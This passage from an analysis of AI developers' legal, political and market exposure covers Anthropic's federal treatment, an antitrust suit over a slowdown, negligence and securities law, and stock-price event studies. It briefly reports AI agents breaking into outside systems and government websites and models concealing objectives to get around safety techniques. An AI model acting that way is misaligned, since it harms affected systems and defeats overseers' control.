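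In the same month that Trump signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of new models, his Commerce Department used an existing power to take two of them off the market. This was the most burdensome action that any American authority took against a frontier model in these years, and its cause is the least clear. The most likely explanation is the models' abilities, since Mythos had already alarmed officials, and the department's willingness to lift the restrictions suggests a specific concern that was resolved. Hostility to Anthropic is also possible.

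In September 2026, Trump mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in a social media post, the same month that Amodei called for a slowdown. The call is the most plausible cause of the post, although the appeals court case was also nearing its end. No new official action followed, and Amodei signed the accord with everyone else.

Anthropic now tells investors in its prospectus that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company lists investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions among the possible consequences. It also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the chance that export controls will return. It still expects to keep speaking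 about AI policy.

A prospectus is a poor guide to how likely its listed risks are, because companies can get into legal trouble for omitting a risk but rarely for including one. Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence that its leaders know about these risks and accept them. That counts against the view that the company warns to lighten its own regulation. Shakeel Hashim's explanation for the draft bill is that Anthropic wanted protection from a capricious executive branch, which fits the prospectus well.

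The lost contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The larger danger, also mentioned in the prospectus, is that commercial customers will delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

### How OpenAI, Google and Meta fared

OpenAI is the most useful comparison, because it had worse incidents than Anthropic but received better treatment from the federal government. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. Its agents had also targeted government websites. Yet the administration does not appear to have imposed any sanction on OpenAI comparable to the Pentagon's label or the export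 restrictions. It invited OpenAI to sign the same voluntary accord as the others.

Google and Meta also signed, and neither appears to have faced a comparable sanction. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has warned of catastrophe for years and backed the September call for a slowdown, while Meta's leaders have mostly avoided the subject or dismissed it. If the administration punished companies for such warnings, Google and OpenAI should have suffered at least a little more than Meta, but there is no sign that they did.

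The companies differ more clearly in whether they opposed the administration's policies. OpenAI, Google and Meta sought relief from state AI laws, which the administration also wanted. Anthropic fought that relief, supported state bills and refused the Pentagon's terms. The best explanation for its treatment is therefore its opposition to the administration's policies, with the dispute over the military contract as the trigger. Its warnings mattered mainly because they gave officials such as Sacks a reason to distrust it. This is only a reasonable guess, because just one company was punished.

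If this explanation is right, a developer can warn of catastrophe fairly safely as long as it doesn't also ask for rules the government dislikes. That would undercut the argument that companies' warnings must be sincere because they hurt the companies that make them, since Anthropic was hurt by its policy advocacy and contract terms. The consequences would also depend on who holds office, and an administration that favoured regulation might treat the same company as an ally.

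### The antitrust suit

Calls for a slowdown have also exposed AI developers to litigation. On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX. The leaders of all four had publicly supported slowing development, which the plaintiffs see as an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press article "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown". The public statements are themselves the alleged offence, whereas in most lawsuits a warning would only be evidence.

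No court appears to have ruled on the claims by early December, so the points below are legal argument based on older cases. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own. The companies can argue that several executives expressed the same opinion in public, while the subscribers can argue that one competitor proposed a slowdown and the others accepted.

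Under a doctrine that began with *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. Amodei's requests for legislation are therefore well protected. A private arrangement among companies to slow AI development would not be, and his September plan also called for companies and democratic governments to work together on the pace of AI.

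A company that slows down alone also faces fairly little antitrust risk, since it can normally decide for itself how fast to release products. Anthropic did this when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that, beyond admitting embedded evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. That condition makes commercial sense, but it worries antitrust lawyers because each company's restraint would depend on its rivals'.

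Good intentions would not protect a joint slowdown from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Informal government approval offers little protection either, and it did not protect the oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940). The White House accord is less risky than a slowdown because it covers audits and oversight, not how much each company produces.

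Successful antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their losses, so even a weak suit adds some exposure. As a hypothetical example, if a slowdown reduced competition and caused 50 million subscribers to overpay by $24 each, their losses would be $1.2 billion and the companies would owe $3.6 billion. A 1% chance of that result is an expected cost of $36 million, which is more than most estimates of the cost of complying with the new state laws.

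The Associated Press reports that Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered in the US Chamber of Commerce's "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without a waiver, a developer that wants everyone to slow down has a legal reason to ask for a law instead of a private agreement. Asking for a law is the safest way for the company to get what it says it wants, though critics may see the request as an attempt at regulatory capture.

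### Warnings as evidence of negligence

A person who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts generally ask whether a reasonable company would have foreseen that kind of harm. Judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

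Suppose a $10 million safeguard would have prevented a $2 billion loss. If the loss had a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss was $20 million, and the developer was careless to skip the safeguard. If the chance was 0.1%, the expected loss was $2 million, less than the safeguard's cost, so skipping it was not careless. A developer that has publicly described the danger will find it harder to argue for the lower probability, and American rules of evidence allow a plaintiff to use a company's own statements against it.

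General warnings are weak evidence that a developer could foresee a particular harm. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but a jury could learn little from that about whether a particular agent was likely to break into a particular company. Specific disclosures create more legal risk for the developer. When Anthropic said that it lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, it gave future plaintiffs a nearly complete statement of what it could foresee. If it had released the model anyway and criminals had used it to shut down a hospital, that statement would have been central to the lawsuit. Because Anthropic restricted access, the statement is also evidence of care.

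OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face breach is worse. It has said its own models caused the breach, so it would have difficulty disputing causation. The reported internal warnings are relevant to whether the breach was foreseeable, and plaintiffs can demand such documents whether or not the company has warned the public. Public warnings therefore add less to a developer's liability than they seem to. A company whose staff wrote alarmed memos while it said nothing publicly would look worse in court than one that had disclosed the same concerns.

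The accord has no penalties, but it could also matter in negligence suits. Courts accept an industry's normal practice as evidence of reasonable care, though *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) established that a whole industry can fall short of that standard. If five signatories have an outside auditor in January and the sixth does not, anyone injured by the sixth company's model can cite the difference as evidence of negligence.

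No court appears to have decided whether a catastrophe warning makes a developer liable. In the closest ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida refused in May 2025 to dismiss negligence and product liability claims over the suicide of a teenager who had used the company's chatbot. The judge had to assume at that stage that the family's allegations were true, and the parties later settled, so the case shows only that such claims can survive a motion to dismiss.

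### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law gives companies a reason to warn. A company that offers shares to the public must describe the material risks, and under the Securities Act of 1933 it can be liable to investors for a misleading registration statement, even if the error was honest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the first registration statement in which a frontier developer that built its reputation on safety had to state its fears in legal language.

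About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's disclosure to investors describe risks, by Nolan's count. Anthropic says its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share the concern. It says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It also warns that a catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover, leaving Anthropic to pay the rest.

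Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not seen as a threat to humanity, had 50,400, so the length is weaker evidence of AI's dangers than the headlines suggested.

Listing a risk does not fully protect a company. A 1995 law shields many corporate forecasts that come with proper cautions, but it excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic would have to rely on a similar but less certain doctrine developed by judges. The federal appeals court that covers California has held, in cases against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023, that a company can mislead investors by describing something as only a possibility when it has already happened. Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems before it filed, so a warning that models might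 escape their controls would be safe only if the company also disclosed those incidents.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates the danger compared with what Anthropic says elsewhere. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, as a fairly ordinary engineering problem. Anthropic can answer that investors can read Amodei's public essays. But an investor who lost money after a disaster could compare the essays with the prospectus and ask why they differ.

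The same warning can therefore lower one kind of exposure and raise another. It protects Anthropic against shareholders who say they were never told, but it also gives people harmed by a model a carefully vetted document in which the company admits it foresaw the danger. OpenAI has not had to make this choice yet. Altman said in September that the company would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reported.

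### Penalties for false safety statements

California's SB 53 deals with such gaps more directly by banning false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the ban, and no court appears to have applied it yet.

The ban covers exaggeration as well as reassurance, so the attorney general could now use subpoenas to investigate critics' accusation that companies invent dangers for commercial reasons. But the good-faith exception would protect most forecasts, and the maximum fine is trivial for a company with Anthropic's revenue.

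The provision's main effect is probably to give companies' lawyers a reason to check an executive's essay about a new model against the company's test results before publication. A developer that told Congress the model was terrifying and told investors it was manageable would have to explain which statement it believed.

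## What stock prices show

Investors lose money when they misjudge what a warning will cost a company, so share prices provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's account of an executive's motives. The most useful day is Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Chipmakers' shares fell that day, while those of several large AI developers rose. The developers' shares would more likely have fallen if investors had expected the call to bring costly rules for them, but most investors were probably thinking about something other than regulation.

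### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much of a share price's movement came from a particular piece of news. The researcher chooses a date and a window around it. Amodei's essay appeared on a Saturday, so investors could first react on the Monday. A one-day window keeps out most unrelated news, while a longer one allows for investors who react slowly or heard the news early. *Weapons and wealth* (Comincioli, Donadelli and Rizzati, 2025) found that defence shares made strong gains around the European Union's Readiness 2030 defence plan, especially before the announcement, so a window that began on the day itself would have missed much of the effect.

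The next step is to estimate how the share would have moved without the news. The usual model is

expected return = alpha + beta × market return

Beta measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, so a share with a beta of 1.7 typically falls 1.7% when the market falls 1%. Alpha is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from several months of daily returns before the window, and then subtract:

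abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Share prices also move for no obvious reason, so the last step is to compare the abnormal return with the share's normal variation, measured by the standard deviation of its abnormal returns on ordinary days. Researchers usually want a move of about two standard deviations before they rule out chance.

### Nvidia's fall on 14 September

Nvidia's shares closed 3.3% lower and the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, fell 0.48%. Suppose that Nvidia has a beta of 1.7, an alpha of zero and daily noise of 2%. These three figures are assumptions, not estimates from Nvidia's past returns. Then

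expected return = 0 + 1.7 × (−0.48%) = −0.8%

abnormal return = −3.3% − (−0.8%) = −2.5%

The abnormal return is about 1.2 standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed, Nvidia would have an abnormal move at least that large, up or down, on about one trading day in five. On these assumptions, Nvidia's fall alone is weak evidence that the essay affected its price.

The choice of beta hardly matters, because the market barely moved. A beta of 1.2 gives an abnormal return of −2.7%, and a beta of 2.2 gives −2.2%. The assumed level of daily noise matters much more. If Nvidia's were 1.2%, the same −2.5% would be just over two standard deviations.

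The index is also an imperfect benchmark. Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, reported that Nvidia pulled the market down more than any other stock that day and that more stocks in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Part of the index's decline was therefore Nvidia's own, which makes the expected fall slightly too large and the abnormal return slightly too small.

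### The rest of the market

Many companies' shares moved, including Nvidia's. In the table below, AMD's return comes from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), Micron's from Xinhua's *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低* (刘, 2026), and the others from *美股收跌* (2026) by 第一财经, a Chinese business outlet. The last column subtracts the S&P 500's return from each company's, which assumes a beta of 1 and an alpha of zero for every company.

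| Company | Return on 14 September | Return minus the S&P 500's |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | +3.1% | +3.6% |
| Meta | +2.7% | +3.2% |
| Microsoft | +2.0% | +2.5% |
| Amazon | −1.3% | −0.8% |
| Nvidia | −3.3% | −2.8% |
| AMD | −4% | −3.5% |
| Micron | −5.3% | −4.8% |

It was a bad day for other reasons too. Brent crude reached nearly $110 a barrel in the morning, with a Saudi pipeline out of service after an attack, and settled at $105.68. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time in nearly three years. The Federal Reserve was due to decide on interest rates that Wednesday, and traders put the chance of a rise at 88%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Higher interest rates reduce the present value of distant profits, and investors had worried for some time that AI shares were too expensive.

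These pressures affected both the big developers and the chipmakers, so the difference between their returns is more informative than either group's return. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose by 2.6% on average, while Nvidia, AMD and Micron fell by 4.2%, a gap of 6.8 percentage points. If the daily standard deviation of that gap is 2 points, which is again an assumption, a 6.8-point gap is more than three standard deviations. Oil prices and bond yields could explain part of the gap if they hurt chipmakers more, but they don't explain why the big developers rose on a day when the market fell.

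A formal study would add a control group of companies that the news should not affect. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a small event study of news about AI agents, shows why. Around an event on 24 February 2026, shares of service vendors, which the news seemed to threaten, traded at about twice their normal volume. Trading in the control group also roughly doubled, so the extra volume revealed little about the vendors.

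### Why chipmakers fell

Chipmakers' shares may have fallen because investors expected AI companies to buy fewer chips. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, makes this argument in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, Luria predicted, they will "stop building data centers and just digest what they have", which would hurt the companies that sell them equipment.

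The largest losses fit a fear of lower spending on data centres better than a fear of regulation. Corning, which makes optical fibre for data centres among other things, fell 13.7%, and Coherent, which makes optical components, fell 12.7%. No proposed AI safety law would impose duties on a company that makes glass fibre. Both companies may have had bad news of their own that day, but a fear of lower spending would explain why their shares fell together with the chipmakers'.

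Regulation could still be the indirect cause, because a law that slowed the training of new models would also reduce chip orders. Some of the proposals that weekend called for a government-imposed slowdown. But the loss would fall on the developer's suppliers rather than the developer. The developer might even save money until customers noticed that its models had stopped improving.

A similar split happened in January 2025, when there was no catastrophe warning to explain it. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared that market reaction with one in July 2026:

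| | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reported very low training costs, and investors concluded that the world might need fewer chips. Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese developer, gave them no such reason to expect lower chip demand. It sold at close to frontier prices, so it mainly meant one more serious competitor for other developers. Alphabet and Meta lost more than Nvidia in the Kimi episode. Taboga didn't adjust these returns for the market and warns that both windows include a lot of other news, such as company earnings and, in July, renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Even so, 14 September looks more like the DeepSeek episode than the Kimi one.

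### Why large developers rose

Luria's argument also explains why the shares of large developers could rise. A company that stops building data centres keeps collecting revenue from the ones it has. Amazon's cash flow similarly surged after it cut back on building warehouses following the pandemic. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told 刘 that slower growth in AI spending might reduce companies' earnings but improve their free cash flow, which would give their share prices some support. Amazon's shares fell on 14 September, however, which doesn't fit this argument well because Amazon is one of the biggest spenders.

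Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought spending wasn't in danger. He argued that Meta and other developers could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. In that case the call for a slowdown hurt the companies that made it and helped their listed competitors, which is the reverse of what critics mean by regulatory capture.

A third possibility is that investors expected all the developers to slow down together. Each developer spends heavily partly because its rivals do, so a joint slowdown would save them all money without changing who is ahead. The subscribers who filed the antitrust suit later that week could presumably cite the rise in Alphabet's shares, since shareholders normally gain when competition weakens. But a one-day rise can't show that an agreement existed, and Luria doubted that the companies were slowing down, because none had announced a halt to training.

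Investors could also have expected rules that favour large incumbents, which would fit the theory that warnings help companies shape regulation. The other stocks that rose that day make this explanation less convincing. Autodesk rose 7.8%, Intuit 5.5% and Adobe 5.3%, according to Choe. These software companies had lost value earlier because investors feared that AI-powered competitors would undercut them. Slower AI progress would give them more time, but a licensing regime for frontier models would do little for them unless it also slowed progress.

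Investors had little reason to expect new federal rules anyway, and any who had worried about them over the weekend had probably stopped by Monday evening. That day, President Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and then told an AI conference that the fears were "a hoax".

The gains are nonetheless some evidence against the view that warnings greatly increase regulatory exposure, because Alphabet and Meta are frontier developers and any federal safety law would cover them. If investors had expected such a law to be very expensive, their shares would have been less likely to rise. The evidence is limited because a share price reflects only the net effect of investors' expectations. If investors expected new rules to reduce Alphabet's value by 1% and expected lower spending to increase it by 4%, the shares would rise by 3%, and the regulatory cost could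 not be seen in the price.

### The recovery

The reaction across the whole market was brief. The S&P 500 fell another 0.45% on Tuesday, according to 第一财经's *美股三大股指全线下挫* (2026). 界面新闻's *美股收盘* (2026) reported that an index of semiconductor shares rose 3.14% on Thursday 17 September and AMD gained more than 6%. By Friday the S&P 500 was down only 0.08% for the week and the Nasdaq index, which contains more technology companies, was up 0.72%, according to 钛媒体's *美股收评*.

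AMD's market value passed $1 trillion the following Monday. In *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally*, Ruberry (2026) linked this to the success of an AI assistant from Meta, a major AMD customer. The Nasdaq closed at a record high the next day (每日经济新闻, *美股三大指数收盘涨跌不一，纳指再创历史新高，存储概念股普涨*, 2026).

Investors may have changed their minds about the slowdown, but price changes over a longer window contain more noise. If Nvidia's daily noise is 2% and each day's noise is independent, the noise over five days is 2% × √5, or about 4.5%. A lasting loss of 2.5% from the essay could easily go undetected. News such as the success of Meta's assistant might also have raised chip shares by more than the call for a slowdown had lowered them.

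### Bills, vetoes and the warnings of 2023

Stock price moves on days when a bill advances or fails should provide clearer evidence than moves after an essay is published, but few researchers have studied them for AI. There appears to be no event study of the SB 1047 veto or of the 2023 warnings, although the exact dates of both are public.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an event study published by the International Monetary Fund, examined the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring for AI jobs earned higher returns than others around the announcement. Some companies that the law was likely to affect therefore did relatively well, as one would expect if investors thought regulation favoured companies already established in Europe. However, the study only compares companies with each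 other, so the proposal could still have hurt all of them. The proposal also predates the catastrophe warnings and the act's special duties for frontier developers.

Newsom announced the SB 1047 veto on a Sunday, so the window for an event study would begin on Monday 30 September 2024. The study would understate the bill's cost to developers because it would measure only the surprise, and investors had known for weeks that a veto was possible. If the bill would have reduced a developer's value by 1%, and investors thought there was a 60% chance of a veto, the share price would already include a loss of 0.4% (1% multiplied by the 40% chance that Newsom would sign). The veto would then raise the price by only 0.4%, not the full 1%.

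An event study of SB 53 would be even less likely to detect an effect. If the law costs a developer $10 million a year indefinitely, and investors discount future costs at 5% a year, the total cost is worth $200 million today. That is 0.005% of the value of a $4 trillion company. Daily noise of 1.5% is 300 times as large, so no event study could detect the cost. A flat share price on the day Newsom signed SB 53 would be consistent with a cost of zero, $200 million or several billion dollars. Event studies can detect a rule that would stop companies from releasing models, but the cost of publishing documents is too small.

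The one-sentence statement on extinction appeared on 30 May 2023, during a rally in Nvidia's stock that had begun with the company's sales forecast the week before. Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time that day, so nobody could separate the statement's effect on stock prices from the rally.

### Studies of AI risk and share prices

Stock prices can also show whether investors demand higher returns from companies that are sensitive to bad news about AI. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) used software to sort 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 into topics, then matched the topics to seven kinds of risk in an MIT database. For each kind with enough matching news, Shen measured how strongly each company's shares moved when that news unexpectedly increased, and whether the more sensitive shares earned different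 returns on average. Economists call a risk "priced" if they do.

| Kind of risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | Priced |
| Privacy and security | Not reliably priced |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Not reliably priced |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Not reliably priced |
| Discrimination and toxicity | No usable news measure, so not tested |
| Human–computer interaction | No usable news measure, so not tested |
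| AI system safety, failures and limitations | No usable news measure, so not tested |

The shares most sensitive to misinformation news earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive (about 6% to 7% a year), after adjusting for other known influences. The result held in all 30 versions of a second test, which used different time periods and adjustments.

The "misinformation" result is relevant to regulation because Shen found that, on the days this news measure peaked, most of the articles were about AI policy, such as the EU's AI Act, American executive orders, state laws and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen's explanation, which was fitted to the results afterwards, is that such news makes future policy clearer. Companies that invest heavily benefit from clearer rules and suffer when rules become less clear, so investors want extra return for holding their shares.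 If that is right, news of regulation isn't simply bad for the companies exposed to it, and a known rule may be better for them than a long argument about what the rule will be.

The study can't show whether investors price the risk of catastrophe. Loss of control would belong mostly under AI system safety, which Shen couldn't test. Weapons belong under malicious use, but that measure also includes scams and fraud that affect one company at a time, so it could easily miss a real effect of weapons risk.

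Bond prices might contain information about catastrophe that share prices don't. In theory, people who expect either extinction or enormous wealth have less reason to save, which should push long-term interest rates up. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied the 15 trading days before and after each of 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025. Long-term US government bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of a closed model and rose by about the same amount around the typical release of an open one. Across all the releases, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Results for shares were too noisy to support a conclusion.

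If the theory is right, investors became slightly less worried (or less hopeful) about extreme outcomes when a company released a closed model, and slightly more so when it released an open one. That would fit the argument that downloadable models are harder to control, but Björkegren mentions several other possible explanations, such as companies borrowing more to make use of open models. The release dates may also have coincided with unrelated market news. The study examined product releases, not warnings, so it doesn't show what investors thought either would do to regulation.

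Model releases seem to affect share prices, perhaps enough to obscure a moderate regulatory cost in the market's reaction to a disclosure like the Mythos announcement. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) ranked companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in the actual use of AI models. Over the five days around a release by a leading developer, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjusting for other influences, though the adjusted figure is only weakly significant.

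### The developers without a share price

Amodei and Altman run the two companies whose exposure matters most here, but neither company was publicly traded on 14 September. The gains at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft therefore show how investors valued those companies after Amodei's warning, but not how they valued Anthropic.

The share prices of investors in the two companies are a poor substitute for the companies' own. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo, the largest loss among companies closely tied to a developer. But Altman had said that weekend that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public, which delayed a large payout to SoftBank. SpaceX, which owns xAI, fell 2% after Musk endorsed the slowdown, though AI is only part of its business. Among American investors, Taboga lists Alphabet in Anthropic, Microsoft in OpenAI, and Amazon in both.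 Alphabet and Microsoft rose on 14 September and Amazon fell, so there is no obvious pattern.

These stakes are also too small a part of each company for its share price to reveal much. If a company worth $3 trillion owns a $90 billion stake in a private developer, that stake is 3% of the company's value. A warning that reduced the developer's value by a tenth should then lower the owner's share price by 0.3%, which is well within normal daily variation.

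Some cryptocurrency exchanges offered futures tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI before either company was listed. In the July 2026 window around Kimi K3's release, Anthropic's fell by 1.8% and OpenAI's by 5.0%. Taboga cautions that few people traded them and that their prices aren't comparable with those of ordinary shares. Similar price data for 14 September would at least show whether investors thought Amodei's call had hurt Anthropic more or less than OpenAI.
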